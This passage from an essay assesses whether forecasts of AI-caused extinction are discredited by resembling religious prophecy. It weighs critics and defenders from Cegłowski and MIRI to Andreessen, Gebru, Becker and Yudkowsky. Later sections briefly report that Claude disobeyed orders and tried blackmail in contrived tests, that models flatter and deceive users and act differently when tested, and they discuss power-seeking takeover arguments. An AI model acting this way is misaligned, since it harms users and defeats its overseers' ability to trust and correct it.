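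The first three kinds depend on a friendly machine and the fourth on a friendly operator of the simulation. None of them is a step in the argument that an unfriendly machine might kill everyone. Cegłowski said that anyone persuaded of that risk has to accept the rest as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on making advanced AI safe, disagreed in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), arguing that beliefs often cluster without depending on one another. De Garis, for example, feared extinction but did not expect uploading to save anybody.

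In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, a reference entry whose first version appeared in 2017, Crockford (2021) uses "millenarianism" loosely, for any belief that technology will suddenly bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. She includes Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Under this definition, a forecast of extinction is millenarian whatever its grounds, so the label can't count against it.

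The wide definition also hides differences between fears. In 2010 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, suggested that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. Some members compared this idea, known as Roko's basilisk, to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. The basilisk is very close to a doctrine of hell, whereas Bostrom's machine kills people because it can use the iron in their blood, whether they deserve it or not.

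### The genetic fallacy

The crudest version of the objection, that a forecast is false because it came from religion, commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim merely by its origin. Cegłowski gave a counterexample in his own talk. Alchemists correctly believed that matter is made of tiny particles and that one metal could become another, though making gold takes a nuclear reaction. MIRI pointed out that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that telling them apart requires looking at the results.

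Cegłowski himself argued more carefully, giving eleven objections to Bostrom's argument on its merits before he turned to religion. He said the resemblance to religion "should make us hesitate" even if those objections failed. That leaves open how much hesitation is justified, and there are two reasonable ways to answer.

### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument aims to show that a person's belief is unjustified, and leaves open whether it is true. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out its general form in a 2011 article on evolution and morality. Some process explains why a person holds a belief, that process does not track the truth, and so the belief is unjustified. If someone believes that a lottery ticket will win because of a dream, the ticket may still win, but the dream gives no reason to expect it. The conclusion also requires that the person has no other good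 grounds for the belief. A critic who uses this argument against AI forecasts therefore has to show that religious inheritance caused the belief, that this inheritance is a poor guide to the future of technology, and that nothing else supports the belief.

The causal claim is harder to establish than the resemblance. Tirosh-Samuelson compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel, who turned the Christian story of God becoming man into a theory of history. She also compares him with Fyodorov, the Russian who wanted science to raise the dead, but she allows that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fyodorov's theology. She reports that Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist, instead traces the resemblance to ambitions and longings that people everywhere share. Geraci's own material contains a similar explanation.

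Two German philosophers had argued over the same problem on a larger scale. Karl Löwith held in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is a secular version of the Christian belief that history is moving towards salvation. Hans Blumenberg answered in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that anyone who claims this must show that the same content passed from one belief to the other. He thought it had not, because Christians expected an event to break into history from outside, while believers in progress extend into the future what people are already doing. He traced the idea of progress partly to astronomy, in which each generation built on the observations of earlier ones.

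Blumenberg thought that modern thinkers had inherited some of Christianity's questions. In his view, Christianity had taught people to expect an account of history as a whole, and when they stopped accepting its answer, they stretched the modest idea of progress to provide one. This describes Kurzweil rather well. He extrapolates from trends in computing, as a believer in progress would, and then claims that the universe will wake up. A critic could attribute the claim about the universe to an inherited question without objecting to the extrapolation.

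The next step, that the cause of a belief is unrelated to whether it is true, is easier to defend for hopes than for fears. People want to live forever, and wanting something is no evidence that it will happen. Hughes reports the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's expected lifetime. A debunker needs this sort of evidence, because a wish to be saved would explain the dates and nothing in engineering would. It is less clear what wish would make people predict their own extermination. Cegłowski suggested that believers enjoy seeing themselves as the few heroes who can save the world. This is possible, but he offered only his impressions of Silicon Valley in support.

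The last step causes the most trouble. Cegłowski fairly summarised Bostrom's case as six premises:

- minds exist;
- the brain is ordinary matter;
- many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than ours;
- computers can still become much smaller and faster;
- an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics;
- it would want to improve itself.

None of these is about salvation, and Cegłowski thought most people would easily accept the second. Whether or not the forecast has a religious origin, a critic who wants to show that they don't support it has to argue about minds and machines, as Cegłowski did. He argued that Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant program on a server might have little power over people. MIRI replied that a program with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the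 cat. Cegłowski also doubted that a complex mind would have a goal as simple as making paper clips. MIRI answered that a corporation can pursue the simple goal of profit by very complicated means.

Scaruffi adds that the inventors of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, grew up outside the United States. He calls the European, Canadian and Japanese research "secular" because it came out of laboratories with little interest in the Singularity, though he wonders whether Moravec and Kurzweil helped revive investment in the field. But if the machines work, they are evidence of what machines can do, even if Moravec and Kurzweil influenced the people who funded them.

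### Failed prophecies as a reference class

The third version relies on the record of failed predictions, so it needs no theory of where the belief came from. People have announced the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. If AI forecasts belong in the same reference class, the set of similar past cases, they are probably wrong too. Cegłowski illustrated this with visitors in robes who come to the door and give an ironclad argument that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener taking the "inside view" would examine the argument, while one taking the "outside view" would consider what the robes suggest about the visitors.

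This is a legitimate use of evidence, and MIRI accepted it as such. How much it should change an estimate is a matter of arithmetic. Consider an invented example with 1,000 dramatic forecasts, of which 10 percent are true. Suppose that 90 percent of the false ones resemble religious prophecy and so do 60 percent of the true ones. Then 810 of the 900 false forecasts have the likeness, and 60 of the 100 true ones. The share of religious-looking forecasts that are true is

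60 / (60 + 810) ≈ 0.07.

Learning that a forecast resembles religion lowers the estimate that it is true from 10 percent to about 7. Lowering the estimate to 1 percent would mean reducing the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so the resemblance would have to be eleven times as probable when a forecast is false as when it is true. At most one in eleven true forecasts of this kind could then look religious, even if every false one did.

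There are reasons to think the real share is higher. MIRI observed that an accurate forecast of the Industrial Revolution's effects, made at its start, would have included some extreme-sounding predictions. Religious likenesses are also easy to find. Scaruffi compares recent books that warn about the power of big technology companies to medieval treatises on Satan and to a 1572 manual for exorcists. If both the enthusiasts and their critics sound religious, the tone doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

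The choice of reference class also matters. Most of the failed prophecies were about a redeemer and a better world. Hughes found few movements that had foretold an end with no redemption. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarök, a new earth rises after the gods fall. He thought the idea of a final catastrophe became popular only in more secular times, and that the list of possible catastrophes had grown since nuclear weapons were invented.

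The historian Thomas Moynihan based his book *X-Risk* (2020) on this distinction. He argued that an apocalypse brings history to its proper conclusion and fulfils the moral order, whereas extinction removes everyone who could find meaning in anything while the universe carries on. People could not take extinction seriously while they assumed that nothing so valuable could disappear from nature for good, and Moynihan traced the discovery of this possibility largely to the Enlightenment. So William Miller, who calculated the date of the Second Coming from the Bible in the nineteenth century, is a poor precedent for someone who worries about an engineered disaster. The two ideas are not completely separate, because a person can hold a secular idea with a millenarian's fervour, and Bostrom too sets a vast and happy future beside the possibility of extinction.

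A critic could also choose a reference class in which the disaster has often happened. A chapter on evolution in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume describes how human hunters wiped out many large mammals and birds. For those animals, the arrival of a more intelligent species was a catastrophe. This class has its own defects, since nobody designed humans to be useful to those animals, but it is no more arbitrary than a class of preachers. The record of failed predictions of human extinction is also flawed, because nobody would be left to record a successful one.

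Even recent cases are hard to score. Before 2000, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Crockford cites this as an example of fear of a technological apocalypse, and notes that very few problems occurred. Hughes recounts that governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations, and that many analysts believe this prevented serious failures. He admits that people still dispute whether all that spending was needed. If the warning prompted the repairs, it counts as a success.

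### When the likeness becomes redundant

MIRI's main reply was that someone who has examined an argument no longer needs to guess at its quality from appearances. A smoke alarm is evidence of a fire, but a person who is already in the kitchen looking at burnt toast learns nothing more from the noise. In the same way, a religious tone is a clue that the reasoning behind a forecast may be bad. For someone who has checked the reasoning, and for whom the tone was only a clue to its quality,

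P(true | reasoning and likeness) = P(true | reasoning).

The equation holds only if people can judge the reasoning well, and Cegłowski doubted that they can. When he lived in Vermont, he would listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found one crank history after another convincing although they contradicted each other. Someone so easily persuaded is right to give appearances some weight, but should be equally wary of Cegłowski's own eleven objections. His advice therefore leads to uncertainty about AI, not confidence that the danger is imaginary.

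MIRI also complained that the outside view works equally well against true and false claims. Norman Borlaug, whose new varieties of wheat are credited with saving as many as a billion people from hunger, would have sounded absurd if he had predicted it. The example benefits from hindsight, because a person who doubted every such promise would be right nearly every time. MIRI answered that missing the rare exception is acceptable when experiments are cheap, but not when they are costly. The invented example illustrates this, since a 7 percent chance of extinction would still be an emergency.

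Cegłowski opened his talk with an example from 1945, when physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction in nitrogen. They calculated that it would not. The fear of burning up the whole world sounds biblical, but counting earlier false alarms would have been a strange way to settle the question. Cegłowski said that physicists understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody understands intelligence. That is a good reason to give arguments about AI less weight, and so to give appearances some weight, but it is not a reason to expect the danger to be small.

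### De Garis as evidence

De Garis both predicted that machines might exterminate humanity and proclaimed a religion of machines, which makes him seem the critics' best example, but his faith and his warning support opposite policies. He used religious language to argue for building artilects. The Terran case against building them needs only the premises that evolved machines are unpredictable and that far more intelligent ones could harm people. An atheist who feels no awe at the cosmos can accept both, and de Garis himself did so before he had a religion.

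De Garis also passes Kelly's test. He expected to die decades before the first true artilect, so a wish to be saved by one cannot explain the dates he predicted. If his faith biased his view of the danger, it would more likely have led him to understate it.

The separation is imperfect here too. A worshipper has a motive to exaggerate his god's power, and the power of artilects is one of the Terrans' premises. Awe may have made de Garis too ready to accept his enormous ratios between artilect and brain. The warning doesn't depend on those ratios, though, because a machine could outwit the people in charge of it without being a trillion trillion times faster than a brain. His forecast of a war is more suspect. Hughes warned that millennialists tend to divide the world into believers and enemies whom they must sweep aside, and the artilect war fits that pattern. De Garis is therefore weak evidence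 that concern about AI risk is religious, and somewhat better evidence that religious thinking can distort predictions about how people will behave.

De Garis's religion matters a great deal to the separate question of what risks he would take. Cegłowski worried that believers in superintelligence would start to treat other people as pawns. MIRI replied that nobody should set the nuclear security budget by their opinion of the temperament of Leo Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb. That is sound advice for judging the size of a danger, but a government choosing someone to control a bomb would have good reason to ask about temperament. A Cosmist who thinks one artilect is worth more than all of humanity might go ahead at odds that almost anyone else would refuse.

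## The religion charge and its answers, 2023 to 2026

Within two months of its release in November 2022, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and governments began to consider how to regulate AI. Until then, mostly scholars and people in the technology industry had compared AI futurism to religion. Now people used the comparison to argue about which dangers those governments should take seriously.

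### Andreessen's cult

On 6 June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words asking people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023). In it, he wrote that people own and control AI as they do any other technology (Andreessen, 2023). Aktagon's summary of the manifesto, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), gives two of his arguments against the fear that AI will kill everyone. The first is that AI doesn't want anything, because it is mathematics and code that evolution never shaped to survive. The second is that the AI safety movement has become a "millenarian apocalypse cult" whose members favour air strikes on data centres and would risk nuclear war.

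The cult argument refers to a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became MIRI, had made in *Time* magazine. He called for a worldwide moratorium on large-scale computing, which governments would enforce by destroying rogue data centres if necessary. This remedy would be monstrous if he were wrong about the danger but might be reasonable if he were right, so the fact that it is extreme is weak evidence about the danger itself.

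Andreessen's argument about wants is better, because it concerns machines rather than the people who fear them. But a chess program wants nothing in his sense, and it still defeats opponents who try to stop it from winning. The test should be whether a machine reliably acts towards an outcome. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, an essay for the religion and politics magazine Arc, describes simulations that the AI company Anthropic ran to test how dangerous its model Claude was. In some of them, Claude disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees. Andreessen could answer that Claude was only producing text, but a blackmail letter can work even if its writer has no desires.

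People who call others cultists can also face the same charge. In October 2023 Andreessen published a second manifesto, promoting "techno-optimism", and a commentary on the Genetic Literacy Project's website called it a "religious catechism" because so many of its sentences begin "We believe". If writing a creed discredits its author's forecasts, it discredits Andreessen's promise of abundance as much as Yudkowsky's warning. By April 2026 Andreessen was making a claim that evidence can test. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), from his firm a16z, gives his view that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon because they overlook how messy a world of eight billion people is.

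### TESCREAL and its Cosmism

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the lineage of AI futurism through seven movements, which they treat as one bundle and call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism (an early libertarian branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Konstantinou, they find that the bundle is rooted in a ranking of people by intelligence, which revives the project of eugenics, and in an eagerness for humanity to become something else.

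The Cosmism in the acronym TESCREAL is Ben Goertzel's, not de Garis's. De Garis would have illustrated Gebru and Torres's complaint better, because he valued one artilect above the whole human race.

The best reply to Gebru and Torres is that belonging to the bundle doesn't predict what a person wants governments to do. Yudkowsky is a transhumanist and a founder of the rationalist movement, yet he wants to stop research that other transhumanists are funding. Torres answered this in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, by pointing out that both men still hope for a benevolent superintelligence, which re-engineered descendants of today's humans might one day build. People who join their campaign should know this, because the alliance may not last once the emergency is over. But the two men's hopes are not evidence of what a superintelligence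 would do if a company built one next year.

### Becker and Ćirković

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, made the same criticism of doomers and utopians. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he attacks plans for superintelligence and for settling Mars, along with the academic study of threats to human survival. He later called Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots" in *The Atlantic*, saying they indulge in the same fantasies as Silicon Valley's executives. In Konstantinou's summary of his view, both camps have faith that a godlike AI will end history, and they differ only over whether that end is good.

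The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, wrote a hostile review of Becker, *The penalty of Adams*, which a journal accepted in March 2026. Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligent AI as an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop corporations from developing it. He writes that vampires would also be worth insuring against if they existed.

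Ćirković is right if Becker wants regulation only to prevent superintelligence, but a company can do plenty of harm while failing to build it. It can use up electricity and money, gain political power, and put unreliable products in charge of people's lives. Ćirković makes the same mistake about space. He thinks Becker contradicts himself by claiming that people will never leave Earth and that trying to leave will waste resources, but both claims can be true.

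Ćirković does not side with Yudkowsky either. He considers the study of existential risks essential, but he calls it "unsupported nonsense" to infer that AI will exterminate humanity because it is the next step in evolution. He points out that bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and that birds and lizards survived the rise of mammals. These examples are a fair answer to the claim that extinction is inevitable, but they are less reassuring for a single species, because a large group can prosper while many of its species disappear. Birds are thriving as a group, even though people hunted the moas of New Zealand to extinction.

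### Two hundred failed dates

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extended Geraci's comparison from people who hope AI will save them to people who fear it. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, imperfect bodies are the corruption, lost jobs are among the trials, and the rescuers are the researchers who work out how to give a superintelligence human values. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the world to end. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

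The six stages fit too many stories to support this conclusion. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers who calculated that one was coming would deserve a hearing even if their warning sounded biblical. The AI version also combines claims from different people, taking the imperfect bodies and the utopia from optimists and the threat from pessimists. Thelot writes that the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise in both the Christian and the AI story. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people can prevent it by not building the machine, and they expect no paradise if people fail.

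The list of dates is better evidence, but for a narrower point. Each prophet on it named a date, and the date passed. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional forecast with no date: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The probability of dying that way is

P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies | someone builds it).

The two hundred failed prophecies give no information about the second factor, because they were not about building anything. The passage of time alone can't refute the forecast either, since that would require a superintelligence to exist and leave people alive.

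But a forecast that no passing year can refute gains no credibility by lasting, and its believers can hold it indefinitely. It needs other support, such as experiments on machines. The list also counts against any claim that the end is near. Yudkowsky has advised young people not to expect a long life, and people who expected the end in their own lifetimes have a very poor record. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated trials, puts the chance of a first success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). After 200 failures that is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. But the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

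Thelot's criticism about who would be saved is more persuasive, and it would stand even if every forecast came true. Uploading, longer lives and places on a rocket would go first to people who could pay for them, and facial recognition systems already misidentify Black and brown faces.

### Fan fiction and the robot God

Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mainly as fan fiction, a genre in which Yudkowsky has written millions of words. He reports that Torres has called Yudkowsky a "techno-cult leader", and he wonders whether the cult is becoming an official creed. But he examines the book's reasoning too.

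Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which produced people who use contraception and artificial sweeteners even though these defeat the purpose their instincts evolved for. They expect training to give machines equally unforeseen preferences. Konstantinou replies that the human behaviour is easy to understand from its history. He adds that a huge range of possible preferences doesn't mean a huge range of likely ones.

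He also criticises instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks the book treats seeking some power as if it were seeking as much as possible. Wanting to cross the street, for example, doesn't compel him to conquer the city. This is a good objection to certainty like that of Yudkowsky, who puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent. It is weaker as reassurance, because a pedestrian has a modest goal and would face severe consequences for attempting a conquest, while a machine with an open-ended goal and little to fear might keep seeking more power.

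Konstantinou thinks dismissing the book would be a mistake. His own fear is that engineers will succeed in making powerful AI obey human values, and that those values will belong to a few executives, investors and military leaders.

Scholars of religion J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen make a related complaint in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* (2026). They argue that talk of a "coming robot God" captures the discussion of AI's risks and diverts it from the growing power of corporations. They trace the myth to the California of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the Esalen Institute, a centre of spiritual experiment, where many engineers were also seekers. This lineage is more specific than the one offered by Geraci's contrast with Japan, though it explains the culture of Silicon Valley better than it explains any particular forecast. Researchers could test the claim about diversion,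 for example by checking whether legislators who worry about extinction do less about monopolies. Scott and Klassen offer no such test, and Konstantinou worries about both problems.

Writers can use religious vocabulary to warn of the danger as well as to dismiss it. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US Marine Corps University's press, proposes "techno-eschatology" as a philosophy of war for a time when machines surpass human intelligence. He wants military leaders to treat the end of civilisation as a serious planning problem.

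### Worshippers and heirs

A few people have embraced the religious label as openly as de Garis did. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Accounts date the founding to either 2015 or 2017, probably because he set the church up in 2015 and the press began writing about it in 2017. The church taught that people should welcome the Singularity, and that worshipping AI would help humans and machines live in harmony.

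Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests the church was not very active. When he reopened it in 2023, he said a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it.

Theta Noir, a collective formed in 2020, began as an album project and later held live rituals for MENA, an imagined AI that will rule benevolently and end inequality. The group calls its work performance art, but the anthropologist Beth Singler classifies it as a new religious movement. Both descriptions may be right, since a ritual can move people even when they know that artists wrote it. Theta Noir is not good evidence of what people in the large AI laboratories believe.

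Some of those who see AI as humanity's successor make their case without appealing to religion. In a 2023 essay that Ćirković quotes, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that future human-level AIs will not be rival aliens but "literally our descendants". De Garis also thought of the artilect as a child, but Hanson's argument is Darwinian. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, so he considers fighting these AIs an evolutionary mistake. However, machines don't inherit human genes, so it is unclear why selection would favour treating them as offspring. Even if selection did favour a preference for machines, it would not follow that people ought to have one.

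Yudkowsky once went further than Hanson. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", he said in 1998, adding that he would side with the machines if he had to choose. He admitted he did not know whether they would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. This was Cosmism in de Garis's sense, expressed as loyalty rather than worship. Yudkowsky later decided that a superintelligence would by default kill everyone, and he is now perhaps the best-known Terran.

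### Geraci since *Apocalyptic AI*

Geraci now holds a chair in religion and culture at Knox College. His later books, according to AI and Faith's *Dr. Robert M Geraci*, include one that compares American and Indian ideas about the future of AI. In his 2024 article he turned from the religion of people who build robots to the religion that robots might have. He suggested that people will recognise a machine as their equal when it asks to join their religious communities, and that churches which turn such robots away may lose the families who love the robots. Geraci worried that machines would share human values too well and pursue power and profit, whereas many researchers worry that machines will not share those values. He also wrote that AI equal to humans was still far off, one of the few times he judged the forecasts himself.

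Coeckelbergh (2026) continues this work in *Artificial Religion*. He attributes ideas about AI both to Western religious culture and to existential longings that people everywhere share, and treats these explanations as compatible. In his endorsement of the book, Geraci calls the religion of AI one of the "major drivers of 21st-century culture".

### What people can now measure

Moravec and Kurzweil argued from the speed of future computers because the machines of their day could do so little. Today's machines can take examinations. In February 2026 Zweibelson reported scores of about 42 to 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and perfect scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

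The machines' behavior is more relevant to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares point to failures of existing models, and Konstantinou lists several besides the disobedience and blackmail in Anthropic's simulations. Many models flatter users and reinforce their existing beliefs, which has contributed to delusions in some cases, and some models deceive people.

Models also seem to behave differently when their situation resembles a test. This makes good results harder to trust, because a model that passes a safety test may not behave the same way once people are using it.

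None of these results proves that AI will exterminate anyone. Anthropic contrived the scenarios in which Claude misbehaved, and flattering users is very different from overpowering them. Nobody has shown that a machine would seek control of the world unprompted, or that it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. But these are now questions about how real systems behave, and experiments can narrow them.

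The promise of transcendence has gained far less support, because exam scores are not evidence of whether an uploaded copy of a mind would be the same person.

### De Garis's predictions in 2026

De Garis predicted that engineers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. Physicists at IBM did this in a narrow sense in 2017, when they wrote and read a bit on one holmium atom using a special microscope at a very low temperature. But de Garis was describing a handheld machine that would hold a trillion trillion bits, about four billion times as many as a thirty-terabyte drive (2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits).

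De Garis was also wrong about the method. He expected builders to evolve brain-like circuits with the help of neuroscience. Companies instead train language models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce a model's errors. But these models are unpredictable, as he feared evolved machines would be, so that premise of the Terrans' argument still stands. Zweibelson describes current models as grown rather than crafted, and notes that engineers cannot trace a bad decision to a faulty part as a mechanic can with a car's brakes.

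De Garis's predictions about money and politics were more accurate. Investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and Konstantinou notes that company heads want the United States to win an arms race with China. But de Garis expected countries to set up national brain-building institutions like NASA, whereas private companies have led the work. It was also not hard in 2008 to foresee rivalry between the two countries.

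He also predicted that people would assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories as the machines approached human intelligence. He meant a general panic that would lead to war between organised camps, so a few isolated attacks would not confirm his prediction. No such war has begun. Yudkowsky proposes using force against data centres, whereas de Garis's Terrans set out to kill the Cosmists.

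The split over who should rule also differs from the one de Garis expected. Konstantinou writes that some researchers think they are building a new intelligent species that will eventually replace humanity. That view is close to Cosmism. The heads of the leading companies are harder to place on either side. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Yet all three are racing to build the technology. Company leaders have also called for regulation, but many resisted California's AI regulation bill, SB 1047.

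This looks more like the ambivalence de Garis found in his lecture audiences than like two armed camps. The American public leans towards worry. In a Pew survey that Konstantinou cites, American adults were more likely than experts to say AI concerned them more than it excited them. But people can worry about AI without wanting to forbid it, so the survey doesn't show how many Americans are Terrans.

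Thirty-seven years after his first essay on artilects, de Garis remains torn between their grandeur and their danger. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a ninety-minute interview he gave in 2026 to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI uncontrollable. In the interview, de Garis treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions, but he doubts that people can guarantee control over machines that keep improving themselves.
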